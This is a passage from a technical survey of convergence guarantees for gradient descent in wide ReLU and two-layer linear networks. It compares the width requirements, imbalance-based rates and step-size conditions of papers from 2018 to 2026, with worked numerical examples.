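For a small angle θ, κ is about 4/θ², while the condition number of H∞ is only about 2π/θ. *Better NTK Conditioning* (2023) reports the same ordering in experiments on ReLU networks of any depth, and finds that the condition number falls further with depth. So the very large width that the ReLU theorem requires does not come from worse conditioning.

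κ ignores zero eigenvalues, because a linear network cannot reduce the errors in those directions anyway. The ReLU theorem requires all n eigenvalues to be positive, because it guarantees that the training loss converges to zero for any labels. Du and Hu could replace the n inputs with as many columns as the rank of the data, but no such reduction is available here, and the required width depends on n itself.

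Adding an input cannot raise λ₀. If two inputs are at an angle of 0.01 radians, λ₀ is at most 0.0016 however well spread the others are, and 1/λ₀⁴ exceeds 10¹¹.

### Counting the neurons that switch

At initialisation, each entry of H is an average over m independent neurons, so it lies within about 1/√m of its limit. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the n × n matrix of these errors has norm at most about n/√m, so a width of order n²/λ₀² keeps the smallest eigenvalue of H above ¾λ₀.

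Suppose now that no weight vector moves farther than a distance R during training. A neuron can switch on the input x(i) only if |w(r)·x(i)| was below R at the start. Since x(i) has length 1, w(r)·x(i) is a standard Gaussian, and the probability of this is at most 2R/√(2π), or about 0.8R. Each entry of H then changes by at most 1.6R on average. Du and colleagues add the changes of all n² entries and apply Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative random quantity exceeds 1/δ times its mean with probability at most δ. The total change is therefore at most 1.6n²R/δ. It stays below λ₀/4, and the smallest eigenvalue above λ₀/2, if

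R ≤ 0.16·δλ₀/n².

For 100 inputs, λ₀ = ¼ and δ = 0.1, this R is about 4 × 10⁻⁷, so the proof allows only about three neurons in ten million to switch between active and inactive on any given input.

The factor 1/√m in front of the network is what keeps the neurons from moving that far. It limits the gradient for each neuron to √(n/m)·‖y − u‖. While the smallest eigenvalue of H stays above λ₀/2, the error ‖y − u‖ decays exponentially at a rate proportional to λ₀. Each neuron therefore travels at most a constant times

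√n·‖y − u(0)‖ / (√m·λ₀),

where u(0) is the vector of starting predictions. The mean of ‖y − u(0)‖² is of order n, and Markov's inequality bounds it by order n/δ. The argument closes if the distance travelled is smaller than R. Solving for m gives the theorem's width, and the table shows where each factor comes from.

| Step in the proof | Factor in the width |
|---|---|
| The changes in n² entries of H must add up to less than λ₀/4 | n⁴/λ₀² |
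| Markov's inequality for these changes | 1/δ² |
| Training takes a time of order 1/λ₀ | 1/λ₀² |
| The gradient adds up contributions from n examples | n |
| The starting error, bounded by Markov's inequality | n/δ |

Two powers of 1/λ₀ come from the distance the weights travel and two from the change that the proof tolerates. The powers of κ in Du and Hu's bound come from the same two sources.

Finite steps add two error terms. Du and colleagues separate the neurons that might switch on a given input from those that cannot, and treat the contribution of those that might switch as a perturbation of the same size as the change in H. The second-order term is at most η²n²‖y − u‖² and must stay below a fraction of ηλ₀‖y − u‖², so η can be at most of order λ₀/n². The diagonal entries of H∞ are all ½, so its largest eigenvalue is at most n/2, and gradient descent on the linearised network could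 use a step size of 2/n. The guaranteed number of steps is therefore larger than the linearised network needs by a factor of at least order n/λ₀.

### Smaller weights, wider layers

Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, extend the theorem to any first-layer scale s between 0 and 1, with the output weights still at ±1/√m. (This is not the 2018 paper on balanced linear networks.) The required width becomes

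m ≥ C·n⁶ / (λ₀⁴ s² δ³).

Reducing s from 1 to 0.1 multiplies the width by 100, and reducing it to 0.01 multiplies it by 10,000.

The scale matters in the counting step, where w(r)·x(i) has standard deviation s and so falls within R of zero with probability up to 0.8R/s. Smaller weights start closer to the point where a neuron switches. The rest of the proof stays nearly the same. H∞ does not depend on s, because multiplying a weight vector by a positive number does not change which inputs activate the neuron. The distance each neuron has to travel does not shrink, because the network must still fit the labels. The permitted distance R therefore shrinks in proportion to s, and m must grow like 1/s² to shrink the actual distance by the same factor.

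The condition is a lower bound on s²m, which also measures how lazy a wide two-layer linear network is. Raising s reduces the required width only up to about s = 1. The starting prediction on each input has variance s²/2, so for larger s the starting error and the distance the weights travel both grow in proportion to s. The same proof then requires a width proportional to (1 + s²)/s², which levels off as s increases.

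The 2019 paper uses small weights to describe the whole course of training, which convergence alone does not require. If s is at most of order εδ/√n and

m ≥ C·n⁷ / (λ₀⁴ s² δ⁴ ε²),

then the error after k steps satisfies

‖y − u(k)‖ = √(Σ (1 − ηλᵢ)^(2k)·(vᵢ·y)²) ± ε,

where λᵢ and vᵢ are the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of H∞. The scale must be small because this formula assumes that the network starts at zero output. Inserting the largest permitted s gives a width of order n⁸/(λ₀⁴δ⁶ε⁴), so halving the tolerance ε multiplies the width by 16.

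According to the formula, gradient descent quickly fits labels that align with the eigenvectors of large eigenvalues. Arora and colleagues checked this on two classes from each of the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR, with 10,000 training images, a width of 10,000 and s = 0.01. True labels aligned well with the top eigenvectors, whereas random labels were spread almost evenly across the eigenvectors, and gradient descent fitted the true labels faster. It was extremely slow to fit labels equal to the eigenvector of the smallest eigenvalue. The predictions held at this width, although even the weaker convergence condition requires a width of more than 10²⁹ for this n and s.

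The factor 1/s² therefore comes from this proof's requirement that the weights stay near their starting values. Small initial weights do not always require a wide layer. *When Both Layers Learn* (2026) proves that gradient descent on both layers of a ReLU network with only two hidden neurons learns a linear target from a number of samples proportional to the input dimension. A smaller starting scale only adds a burn-in time proportional to log(1/s), as in the scalar example with two small weights. However, the result covers only a linear target and does not show how networks with small initial weights fit arbitrary labels.

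### Order n² with paired neurons

Du and colleagues expected sharper probability bounds to reduce the width, and in 2019 Song and Yang reduced it to order n⁴/λ₀⁴. They replaced Markov's inequality with a sharper concentration inequality, which keeps the change in every entry of H below about 2R simultaneously. The norm of the total change is then at most 2nR instead of a multiple of n²R/δ, which removes two powers of n from the width. Their title describes the width as quadratic, but Munteanu, Omlor and colleagues (2022) point out in *Bounding the Width of Neural Networks via Coupled Initialization* that Song and Yang reach n² only under extra conditions. The inputs must be well spread, with |x(i)·x(j)| at most a constant divided by √n, and the starting H must lie within a constant of its limit with high probability.

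*Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025) credits Oymak and Soltanolkotabi with a further reduction in the required width. In their result, gradient descent converges at a geometric rate if the square root of the number of parameters exceeds the number of training examples, n. A first layer with m neurons and d₀ inputs has m·d₀ weights, so this condition corresponds to a width of about n²/d₀.

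Munteanu and colleagues prove convergence at a width of order n²/λ₀², up to a logarithm, for any inputs of length 1 with λ₀ > 0. Like Chizat and colleagues, they draw the neurons in pairs with opposite output weights, so the starting output is exactly zero. They also drop the factor 1/√m in front of the network. As in the theorem of Du and colleagues, gradient descent trains only the first layer, and the number of steps is of order (n²/λ₀²)·log(1/ε).

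A larger initialisation scale can also reduce the width required. Since max(cz, 0) = c·max(z, 0) for any positive c, a network with output weights ±1 and first-layer scale 1 computes the same function as one with output weights ±1/√m and first-layer scale √m. With the sharper concentration inequality, s²m must exceed a constant times n⁴/λ₀⁴, and setting s = √m turns this into m ≥ C·n²/λ₀². Munteanu and colleagues note that dropping the factor 1/√m alone brings no improvement, because the starting output also grows. The pairing makes the starting output zero, which removes the limit at s = 1.

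An even larger scale would not further reduce the width required in this proof, because the proof already needs a width of order n²/λ₀² to make the starting H close to H∞. The next table uses n = 100, λ₀ = ¼ and δ = 0.1, with all unspecified constants set to 1 and logarithms ignored.

| Result | First-layer scale s (output weights ±1/√m) | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues | 0.01 | 2.6 × 10²¹ |
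| Arora and colleagues | 0.1 | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ |
| Du and colleagues | 1 | 2.6 × 10¹⁷ |
| Song and Yang | 1 | 2.6 × 10¹⁰ |
| Munteanu and colleagues | √m, with paired neurons | 160,000 |

Any convergence guarantee for arbitrary data needs a width m of at least order n. Munteanu and colleagues show this by placing n points evenly on a circle with alternating labels. Along a suitable closed path through these points, the output of a ReLU network is piecewise linear, and the number of times its slope can change is at most proportional to m. Fitting the labels requires a slope change within every three consecutive points, so m must grow at least in proportion to n. The gap between order n and order n² remains open.

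### One wide layer in a deep network

Nguyen (2021), in *On the Proof of Global Convergence of Gradient Descent*, bounds the smallest eigenvalue of the Gram matrix from below without counting switches. When gradient descent trains all layers, the Gram matrix is a sum of positive semidefinite terms, one for each layer, so its smallest eigenvalue is at least that of any single term. Nguyen keeps only the output layer's term, FFᵀ, where the n rows of F are the outputs of the last hidden layer on the training inputs. FFᵀ does not contain the derivative of the ReLU, which jumps when a neuron switches. The ReLU's output never changes by more than its input does, so F varies continuously with the weights even when neurons switch.

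Three conditions require α, the smallest singular value of F at initialisation, to be large compared with the initial loss and the norms of the initial weights. When they hold, each step multiplies the loss by at most 1 − ηα²/8. The last hidden layer needs at least n units because F must have rank n, but the other layers can have any width.

Some starting points satisfy the conditions at width exactly n. In one construction, the output layer is zero and the other layers are chosen so that α > 0, then multiplied by a large number β. With L layers, the left-hand side of the main condition grows like β^(2(L−1)) and the right-hand side only like β^(L−1), so the condition holds once β is large enough. A large scale with zero output again replaces width, but the permitted step size shrinks, and for two layers the guaranteed number of steps grows like β².

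For random weights, Nguyen uses LeCun initialisation, in which the variance of each weight is one over the number of inputs to its layer. With two layers, α² grows like m while the right-hand side of the decisive condition grows like n√m, so a width of order n² is enough. This assumes random inputs of length √d₀, a bounded number of outputs, and an input dimension d₀ that grows like a power of n. The last assumption keeps the smallest eigenvalue of the expected FFᵀ/m, which takes the place of λ₀, above a constant.

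Deeper networks need a change to the initialisation. The last hidden layer, of width M, has a large weight matrix, and with standard LeCun output weights the changes in earlier layers could move F too much. Nguyen therefore reduces the variance of the output weights from 1/M to M^(−4/3), which gives the output layer a squared norm of about M^(−1/3). This has to be smaller than a constant over n·max(m, d₀), where m is the width of the other hidden layers, and so

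M ≥ C·n³·max(m, d₀)³,

up to logarithms. The depth counts as a constant, the inputs are independent draws from a distribution with strong concentration properties, and the failure probability is small only if m and d₀ are not too small compared with n. The width is close to n³ when m and d₀ are small powers of n. For 10,000 examples with 100 features, the formula already gives 10¹⁸. The best earlier result for this setting needed order n⁸ units in every hidden layer.

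### Gram matrices at practical widths

The proofs so far use width to show that the weights stay near their start. Aich, Aich and Wade (2025), in *From Sublinear to Linear*, separate this step from the rest of the argument. If the Gram matrix starts with smallest eigenvalue λ₀ and changes by at most K per unit of distance in the weights, then the loss satisfies a PL inequality within distance ρ of the start, with constant μ = λ₀ − Kρ. This holds at any finite width for which μ is positive. But they assume that gradient descent with a fixed step size stays in that region, which is the hard part to prove in the other theorems.

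Their experiments show that the assumption can fail in a wide network. In a test on two classes of MNIST, a network of width 1,024 left the region at a step size of 0.001, and its weights moved 1.87. Halving the step size reduced the distance to 0.158 and restored the behaviour the theory predicts.

### General architectures (2026)

Wang (2026), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures*, proves convergence under much weaker conditions on width, but without a linear rate. The theorem covers residual networks of feedforward, convolutional and attention blocks, including transformers that normalise the input of each block. It assumes squared loss on N examples with d outputs each, and the joint distribution of the inputs must have a density. The labels can be arbitrary.

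Every block must be real-analytic, meaning that it equals its Taylor series near every point, and the block and its derivatives may grow at most polynomially. Tanh, softmax and GELU (a smooth relative of the ReLU) meet these conditions, but the ReLU does not because it has a kink at zero.

The theorem requires one layer to have more than N·d parameters. It also requires that, for almost all weights, there is some set of inputs to that layer for which the derivatives of the N·d network outputs with respect to the layer's parameters are linearly independent. A GELU block wider than N·d just before the final linear layer is enough, and no other layer has to be wide. Linear networks violate the independence condition whenever there are more examples than input dimensions, so the theorem does not settle the comparison of Du and Hu with Arora, Golowich and colleagues.

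The last assumption limits how strongly the gradient can push the weights away from some reference stationary point. Wang shows that, given a fixed threshold for the gradient norm, every continuously differentiable loss satisfies this assumption with some constant. A worse constant leads to a smaller step size.

Under these assumptions, gradient descent reaches a region where the gradient norm is below the threshold, from all starting weights except a set of measure zero. The step size must be below a limit that depends on the start and must avoid finitely many exceptional values, and the blocks may need an arbitrarily small rescaling. Until the gradient falls below the threshold, step k multiplies the loss by at most

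1 − aημ(k)/N,

where a is a positive constant and μ(k) is the smallest eigenvalue of the Gram matrix at that step. Wang proves that μ(k) is positive at every step, but not that it stays above a fixed value. In the ReLU theorem, the lower bound λ₀/2 holds throughout training and gives a linear rate. Without such a bound, the loss may fall more slowly or stop falling before it reaches zero. Wang also proves that any stationary point outside the exceptional set is a global minimum, but gradient descent can approach a stationary point inside that set without ever entering it.

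Independent Gaussian weights have probability zero of falling into a set of measure zero, so the theorem applies to them at any positive scale, without balance or a deficiency margin. The scale matters only through the step size. Wang works this out for Xavier initialisation, which gives the entries of an a × b matrix the variance 2/(a + b). The expected squared norm is then 2ab/(a + b), which is between one and two times the smaller dimension. It is about 20 for both a 10 × 10,000 matrix and a 10 × 1,000,000 matrix.

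The norm of all the weights is therefore of order √(rL), where L is the depth and the effective dimension r is the maximum of min(rows, columns) over the weight matrices. The step size need not be smaller than order 1/(1 + √(rL))^q if the loss and its gradient are not too large at this distance from the origin, the reference stationary point is not much farther from the origin than the starting point, and the gradient threshold is at least of order 1/√(rL). The exponent q depends on the architecture, and Wang does not give its value.

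The largest width can affect this bound only through r. In a transformer, the wide feedforward matrices connect to a much narrower representation, so widening them leaves r unchanged. In a plain network with m × m matrices between its hidden layers, r equals m, so the permitted step size shrinks as the network gets wider.

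## Two-layer linear networks without balance or very large width (2021 to 2025)

Wang's theorem covers Gaussian weights at any positive scale but gives no linear rate. For two-layer linear networks, several papers prove a linear rate under almost equally mild conditions on the starting weights. They use the imbalance between the layers, which Arora and colleagues treated in their 2018 theorem as an error that must stay small. *On the Explicit Role of Initialization on the Convergence and Implicit Bias* (Min, Tarmoun and colleagues, 2021) derives a convergence rate from this imbalance.

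### A rate from the imbalance alone

Suppose that there are d outputs, that the inputs span r dimensions, and that the nonzero eigenvalues of XᵀX all equal 1. Only the part of W(1) that acts on the span of the inputs affects the training loss, so let W(1) stand for that part, a matrix with m rows and r columns. Define

D = W(1)W(1)ᵀ − W(2)ᵀW(2),

which is the imbalance with its sign reversed. Gradient flow keeps D constant, so its eigenvalues at the start are also its eigenvalues at the end.

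The smallest eigenvalue of the preconditioner P is the smallest eigenvalue of W(1)ᵀW(1) plus the smallest eigenvalue of W(2)W(2)ᵀ, and D bounds both terms from below. Write λ_k for the k-th largest eigenvalue of a matrix. Since W(1)W(1)ᵀ equals D plus a positive semidefinite matrix, and adding such a matrix never lowers an eigenvalue, the smallest eigenvalue of W(1)ᵀW(1) is at least λ_r(D). In the same way, the smallest eigenvalue of W(2)W(2)ᵀ is at least λ_d(−D). Neither term can be negative, so every eigenvalue of P is at least

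Δ = max{λ_r(D), 0} + max{λ_d(−D), 0}

for the whole of training. The excess loss therefore decays at least as fast as e^(−2Δt). For other data, the exponent gains a factor equal to the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of XᵀX.

Min and colleagues call Δ the level of imbalance. If the hidden layer has at least r + d units, D usually has r positive eigenvalues, d negative ones and the rest zero, and Δ is the gap between the smallest positive eigenvalue and the negative eigenvalue closest to zero. The gap is large if one layer's weights are much larger than the other's, or if the two layers use different directions of the hidden space, as wide Gaussian layers do.

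For example, with ten inputs, one output, m = 10,000 and s = 0.1, the imbalance is nearly 700,000 times too large for the 2018 theorem. Here the same imbalance makes Δ at least about 187, so the loss falls at a relative rate of at least 374. The true rate is about 400.

### Adding the product of the layers

If the level of imbalance is zero, the argument above guarantees nothing, but the flow can still converge quickly when the end-to-end matrix W is far from rank-deficient. Min and colleagues combined both effects in one bound. Besides Δ it uses two spreads,

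Δ₊ = max{λ₁(D), 0} − max{λ_r(D), 0},
Δ₋ = max{λ₁(−D), 0} − max{λ_d(−D), 0},

which measure how unequal the positive and the negative eigenvalues of D are. Let σ_k be the k-th largest singular value of W on the span of the inputs, or zero if k exceeds the smaller of r and d. The relative rate at which the excess loss falls is then at least

√((Δ₊ + Δ)² + 4σ_d²) − Δ₊ + √((Δ₋ + Δ)² + 4σ_r²) − Δ₋.

For two scalar weights, both spreads are zero and the expression equals the exact rate from the scalar example, 2√(d² + 4(uv)²). If W = 0, it equals 2Δ. If the layers are balanced, it equals 4σ_min(W) when r = d and 2σ_min(W) otherwise. Large spreads reduce the product's contribution, and in the limit the bound tends to 2Δ.

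When r and d differ, no better bound can be derived from D and W alone. For any given imbalance and product, Min and colleagues construct weights and a target for which the rate equals the bound. For other targets the flow can be much faster, because the bound is calculated as if the whole error lay in the slowest direction.

### Why a margin no longer needs balance

Let x be the smallest eigenvalue of W(2)W(2)ᵀ and z the corresponding unit eigenvector. Substituting the definition of D gives

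(W(2)W(2)ᵀ)² = WWᵀ − W(2)DW(2)ᵀ.

Multiplying by z on both sides turns the left-hand side into x². On the right, the first term is at least σ_d², and the second subtracts at most λ₁(D)·x if λ₁(D) is not negative. Solving x² ≥ σ_d² − λ₁(D)·x for x gives

x ≥ ½(√(λ₁(D)² + 4σ_d²) − λ₁(D)).

The bound from the quadratic inequality is never negative, and when there are no more outputs than input directions, it is positive whenever W has full rank, however large the imbalance. Arora and colleagues subtract an error proportional to the imbalance from the balanced bound, so their estimate becomes useless once the error is larger than the bound.

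As in the 2018 proof, a positive deficiency margin c keeps σ_min(W) at or above c. The margin alone therefore guarantees a linear rate, but imbalance lowers that rate. With fewer outputs than inputs, c = ½, and Δ = 0, the guaranteed relative rate is 1 when the spread Δ₊ is 0, 0.41 when it is 1, and 0.005 when it is 100. For the same margin and a target of norm 1, the 2018 theorem allows an imbalance of only about 0.0001.

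Independent Gaussian weights with several outputs almost never start with a margin, so this result matters mostly later in training. Once the product of the weight matrices is closer to the target than any rank-deficient matrix is, the margin guarantees a linear rate from then on. Under gradient flow, this holds for two layers with any imbalance. It doesn't contradict the diverging example of Arora and colleagues, because that example relies on too large a step size.

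### The window of scales

In a wide Gaussian layer, the level of imbalance and the starting preconditioner are both about 2s²m, while the starting output is of size s²√m. A wide enough layer can therefore have a large level of imbalance and a small starting output.

Min and colleagues set s = m^(−α) with α above ¼ and at most ½. They prove that Δ exceeds s²m with probability at least 1 − δ if

m > 16·(√(d₀ + d) + ½·log(2/δ))²,

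where d₀ is the number of inputs. For ten inputs, ten outputs and δ = 0.01, this is about 810 units. Du and Hu's condition for the same two-layer problem, with whitened inputs and an orthogonal target, comes to more than 90 million units from two of its constants alone, although it covers gradient descent with finite steps and the 810 units are for gradient flow.

Two requirements set the ends of the range of α. As the layer widens, the guaranteed rate stays above a fixed positive value only if s²m does, so s must be at least of order m^(−1/2). The starting output and loss stay bounded only if s²√m does, so s must be at most of order m^(−1/4). The table omits the constants in these bounds, which depend on the target and on the numbers of inputs and outputs.

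| Width m | Smallest s, m^(−1/2) | Largest s, m^(−1/4) | Largest divided by smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.32 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.032 | 32 |

The ratio of the upper end to the lower end of the window for the initialisation scale s grows with the width m as m^(1/4). Du and Hu's initialisation, s = (md)^(−1/4), lies at the upper end when there is one output. At the lower end, s²m is constant, which is the scaling Zhang and Peyré use.

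Gradient flow can also converge from scales outside the window. The guarantee becomes loose below the window, as the next table shows for one input, one output, a width of 10,000 and a target of 1. The last two columns give the time gradient flow needs to reduce the error a thousandfold, first estimated from the level of imbalance alone and then calculated from the exact equations.

| Scale s | Level of imbalance Δ | Size of the starting output | Guaranteed time | Actual time |
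|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 200 | 1 | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| 0.01 | 2 | 0.01 | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.0001 | 345 | 6.1 |

At s = 0.001, the product of the layers soon supplies most of the rate, which a bound based only on the starting imbalance doesn't include. The table also overstates the advantage of large weights, because gradient descent needs smaller steps when the preconditioner is larger. Multiplying the actual times by the final value of the preconditioner gives rough step counts of 7, 7 and 12.

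The upper end of the window matters when the inputs do not span the whole input space, because part of the random starting output then survives training. Min and colleagues prove that the trained end-to-end matrix differs from the smallest matrix that fits the data by at most a constant times s²√m, where the constant depends on the data and the dimensions. The bound requires a width of order h₀^(1/(4α−1)), which grows towards the upper end of the window and is h₀² at α = 3/8. Here h₀ is polynomial in the dimensions and also depends on the conditioning of the data. They tested the prediction at the lower end of the window, using 500 input dimensions, 100 training examples, one output and widths from 500 to 10,000. The distance to the smallest solution fell like 1/√m, as s²√m does there.

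### Gradient descent with finite steps

*Linear Convergence of Gradient Descent for Finite Width Over-parametrized Linear Networks* (Xu, Min and colleagues, 2023) extended the argument from gradient flow to gradient descent on the squared loss. Finite steps change D, but the total change is small if the steps are small, as in the 2018 proof.

Arora and colleagues require the imbalance to stay tiny, whereas Xu and colleagues only require the change in imbalance to be small compared with the level of imbalance or the margin.

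In 2025, Xu and colleagues extended the result to other losses. They assume that the loss ℓ(W), a function of the end-to-end matrix W, is K-smooth and μ-strongly convex. For the squared loss, K and μ are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of XXᵀ, so K/μ is the data condition number κ. Strong convexity then requires the inputs to span the input space. Logistic loss with a squared penalty on W also satisfies both assumptions.

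In place of global PL and smoothness constants, which do not exist here, Xu and colleagues derive constants that hold at the current weights, along the direction of the next step. Let P be the preconditioner without the data, λ_min(P) and λ_max(P) its extreme eigenvalues, and ℓ the current loss, with its minimum set to zero. The local PL constant is

μ(t) = μ·λ_min(P),

and the local smoothness constant is

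K(t) = K·λ_max(P) + √(2Kℓ) + 3K·λ_max(P)·√(2Kℓ)·η + 6K²·σ_max(W)·ℓ·η².

A step of size η below 2/K(t) multiplies the loss by at most 1 − 2μ(t)η + μ(t)K(t)η². This bound is smallest at η = 1/K(t), where it equals 1 − μ(t)/K(t). All terms of K(t) except the first go to zero as the loss does, so the permitted step grows during training.

In the earlier example with ten whitened inputs, one output, m = 10,000 and s = 0.1, the eigenvalues of P lie between about 194 and 206, and the starting loss is typically about 5.5 for a target of norm 1. K(t) is then about 219. The first step reduces the loss to at most 11 per cent of its previous value, and steps near the minimum reduce it to at most 6 per cent. At these rates the loss falls by a factor of a million in six or seven steps, whereas Du and Hu's guarantee gives about 160.

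A guarantee for the whole run requires bounds on P that use only the starting weights. Xu and colleagues define α₁, a lower bound on λ_min(P) that depends on the spectrum of D and on the margin, as in the bound of Min and colleagues. They also define α₂, an upper bound on λ_max(P) that depends on the largest eigenvalues of D and −D, the size of the target and the starting error. If α₁ > 0 and the step sizes are small enough, the loss converges to its minimum at a linear rate.

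### Almost every start, but at what rate?

Two lemmas in the 2025 paper give conditions for α₁ > 0. Lemma 3.3 shows that α₁ is positive almost surely if the width is at least the number of inputs plus the number of outputs, m ≥ d₀ + d, and the weights are drawn independently from any one continuous distribution. The proof puts the columns of W(1) and W(2)ᵀ side by side in a matrix with d₀ + d columns. These columns are linearly independent with probability one, so D has d₀ positive and d negative eigenvalues and hence a gap. The lemma covers Gaussian and uniform weights of any scale. With ten inputs and ten outputs, 20 hidden units are enough.

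Almost surely, α₁ is nonzero, but this gives no lower bound on its size. If there is no margin, dividing all weights by 1,000 divides α₁ by a million, and the lemma still applies. Even at a fixed scale, α₁ can be arbitrarily small in an unlucky draw.

Lemma 3.4, which comes from the work of Min and colleagues, gives a usable size. For s = m^(−p) with p between ¼ and ½, α₁ is at least m^(1−2p), or s²m, with probability 1 − δ, but the width must exceed a polynomial in d₀, d and 1/δ. The calculation behind it gives

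α₁ ≥ 2s²·(√m − √(d₀ + d) − ½·log(2/δ))²

as long as the expression in brackets is positive. For ten inputs, ten outputs and δ = 0.01, the right-hand side is about 17s² at m = 100 and 1,200s² at m = 1,000. At the 20 units that satisfy Lemma 3.3, the bracket is negative and the calculation gives no bound.

A tiny α₁ costs more than a slow flow, because the step size depends on it too. The theorem requires a first step η₀ below the square of log(1 + α₁/(2α₂)), and its guaranteed PL constant is

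μ·(α₁ − 2α₂·(e^√η₀ − 1)).

If K, μ and α₂ all equal 1 and α₁ is 0.001, the best first step is about 10⁻⁷, and the guaranteed reduction of the loss is less than one part in ten billion per step.

The theorem allows the step size to grow by a factor of at most √(1 + η₀²) per step. From η₀ = 0.001, a tenfold increase takes about 4.6 million steps. A more general version in the appendix replaces the exponent 2 with any number above 1. With 1.01, the value Xu and colleagues use in most of their experiments, the same increase takes about 4,900 steps.

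### The condition number of the preconditioner

Near the minimum, the local factor 1 − μ(t)/K(t) becomes

1 − (μ/K)·λ_min(P)/λ_max(P).

Gradient descent on the plain linear model has the factor 1 − μ/K, so the second layer slows training by a factor of the condition number of P. In 2023, Xu and colleagues obtained a rate that depended on the square of this number. They inserted the change in W into the smoothness inequality of the plain loss, where the first-order term lowers the loss by at least η·λ_min(P)·‖∇ℓ‖² and the second-order term raises it by at most ½Kη²·λ_max(P)²·‖∇ℓ‖². With the best η for these bounds, the rate depends on (λ_min(P)/λ_max(P))².

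The 2025 proof compares both terms with the squared norm of the gradient with respect to the weights, ∇ℓᵀP∇ℓ. The second-order term then contains only one factor of λ_max(P), and the proof uses λ_min(P) only once, in the PL inequality. Near the minimum, the training algorithm is the same apart from the step size, so most of the improvement comes from the tighter analysis.

If the condition number of P is 10 and the data are whitened, the new factor guarantees a millionfold reduction of the loss in about 130 steps, and the squared one in about 1,400. The 2023 proof also needs slack for the drift of D, which reduces the ratio by at least a factor of three before squaring and so raises the count to at least about 12,000.

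Section 3.5 of the 2025 paper gives a condition under which the slowdown disappears. For s = m^(−p) with p strictly between ¼ and ½, the ratio α₁/α₂ is at least 1 minus a term of order m^(2p−1), with high probability when the width is large enough. Since m^(2p−1) = 1/(s²m), the bound on the condition number approaches 1 when s²m is much larger than the target and the starting error. At a width of 2,000, m^(2p−1) is 0.03 for p = 0.275 but 0.68 for p = 0.475. A remark in the appendix that a smaller p lowers α₁/α₂ therefore contradicts the theorem.

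The condition number of P at initialisation doesn't depend on s. For ten inputs and ten outputs, it is about 1.8 at width 500 and 1.3 at width 2,000. The scale matters during training, because a larger s²m makes training lazier and keeps P closer to its initial value, so the fast rate is a result for the lazy regime.

An imbalanced start can make gradient flow converge faster than it does on plain regression, but the guarantees for gradient descent do not show this advantage. Xu and colleagues proved in 2023 that their guaranteed convergence factor is never below 1 − 1/κ, the best factor for plain regression.

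### Experiments

Min and colleagues compared widths of 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 on a factorisation problem with 20 inputs and a small random target. At width 30 the spreads were larger than the level of imbalance. The loss fell quickly at first and then more slowly, because only the error in the slow directions remained. The bound was accurate only late in training. At width 1,000 the rate hardly varied and the bound was close throughout.

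In another experiment, Min and colleagues kept the starting end-to-end matrix fixed and changed the relative size of the layers. The network had 500 inputs, 500 hidden units and one output, and the first and second layers had scales of 0.1 and 0.1, 0.5 and 0.02, or 0.05 and 0.2. At a fixed small step size, more imbalanced starts converged faster, and an exactly balanced start with the same end-to-end matrix was slowest. They caution that this does not show how to speed up gradient descent in practice, where the step size is often close to the largest stable one.

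In 2023, Xu and colleagues ran experiments at width 1,000. They first compared their step sizes with those of Arora and colleagues on networks with 20 inputs and one output, using a balanced start close to the target, where the 2018 assumptions hold. Their step sizes were larger, and gradient descent converged considerably faster with them. They then trained networks with 20 inputs and 20 outputs from Gaussian weights that had a large imbalance and no margin, with 50 runs per setting. The loss still converged at a linear rate, and the theoretical bound followed it fairly well.

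The main experiments of 2025 used ten inputs, ten outputs, widths of 500, 1,000 and 4,000, and three noise levels, with 30 runs each. The bound followed the loss well in all nine settings. However, Xu and colleagues drew the weights with s = 1, far above the window, and built the target from the starting weights plus noise. Unless the noise is very large, such a network starts close to a minimum relative to the size of P, and P hardly changes. These runs test the bound where it is easiest to satisfy, and they provide little evidence about small weights and an unrelated target.

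The new step-size rule also beat the 2023 rule and backtracking line search, which tries a large step and shrinks it until the loss falls enough. The settings put the line search at a disadvantage. It accepted a step only if the loss fell by at least 90 per cent of the decrease the gradient predicted, which in the usual form of line search limits the step to about 0.2/K when the curvature is K. It also shrank each rejected step tenfold.

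Another experiment used five-dimensional data and s = 1/√m to compare the network with plain gradient descent. As the width grew, the network came close to the plain model's rate late in training.

### Were the earlier assumptions unrealistic?

Xu and colleagues write that Arora and colleagues "impose unrealistic assumptions on the initialization", namely a large margin and a small imbalance, and that Du and Hu "assume large initialization and large width".

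The criticism that the 2018 theorem's assumptions are unrealistic is fair for independent Gaussian layers, which are far from balanced and, with several outputs, almost never have a deficiency margin. But the theorem accepts any positive margin, however small, and with one output the balanced initialisation of Arora and colleagues meets both conditions in nearly half of all draws. A user who is free to choose the weights can therefore satisfy the assumptions in that case.

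Du and Hu do need a very large width, and their initialisation is large when measured by s²m. But Xu and colleagues overstate the effect when they say that the restrictive assumptions of both papers lead to rates that "substantially differ" from those of the plain model. Du and Hu's guaranteed factor is 1 − 1/(12κ), compared with 1 − 1/κ for plain regression. Their width keeps P well conditioned, so squaring its condition number would worsen the bound by only a constant factor.

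With d₀ + d units and any scale, the newer theorems guarantee that gradient descent converges at some linear rate, which neither older theorem does. For a rate close to that of plain regression, they still require a wide layer and a large s²m, as Du and Hu's theorem does, though the explicit width in the work of Min and colleagues is far smaller than Du and Hu's. The newer theorems cover only two layers, whereas those of Arora and colleagues and of Du and Hu cover any depth.

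## Two-layer linear networks at a fixed scale: Zhang and Peyré (2026)

The earlier two-layer guarantees come close to the speed of plain regression only when s²m is large, which makes training lazy. Zhang and Peyré hold s²m fixed as the layer widens, so training does not become lazy. They prove a linear rate that depends on the starting weights only through one number, the support gap. For independent Gaussian weights, a width proportional to the number of inputs plus outputs is enough to preserve this rate.

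### Following the covariance of the neurons

Take a network with d₀ inputs, d outputs and m hidden neurons. Neuron i has a vector u(i) of incoming weights and a vector v(i) of outgoing weights. Zhang and Peyré write the end-to-end matrix as an average over the neurons,

W = (1/m) Σ v(i)u(i)ᵀ.

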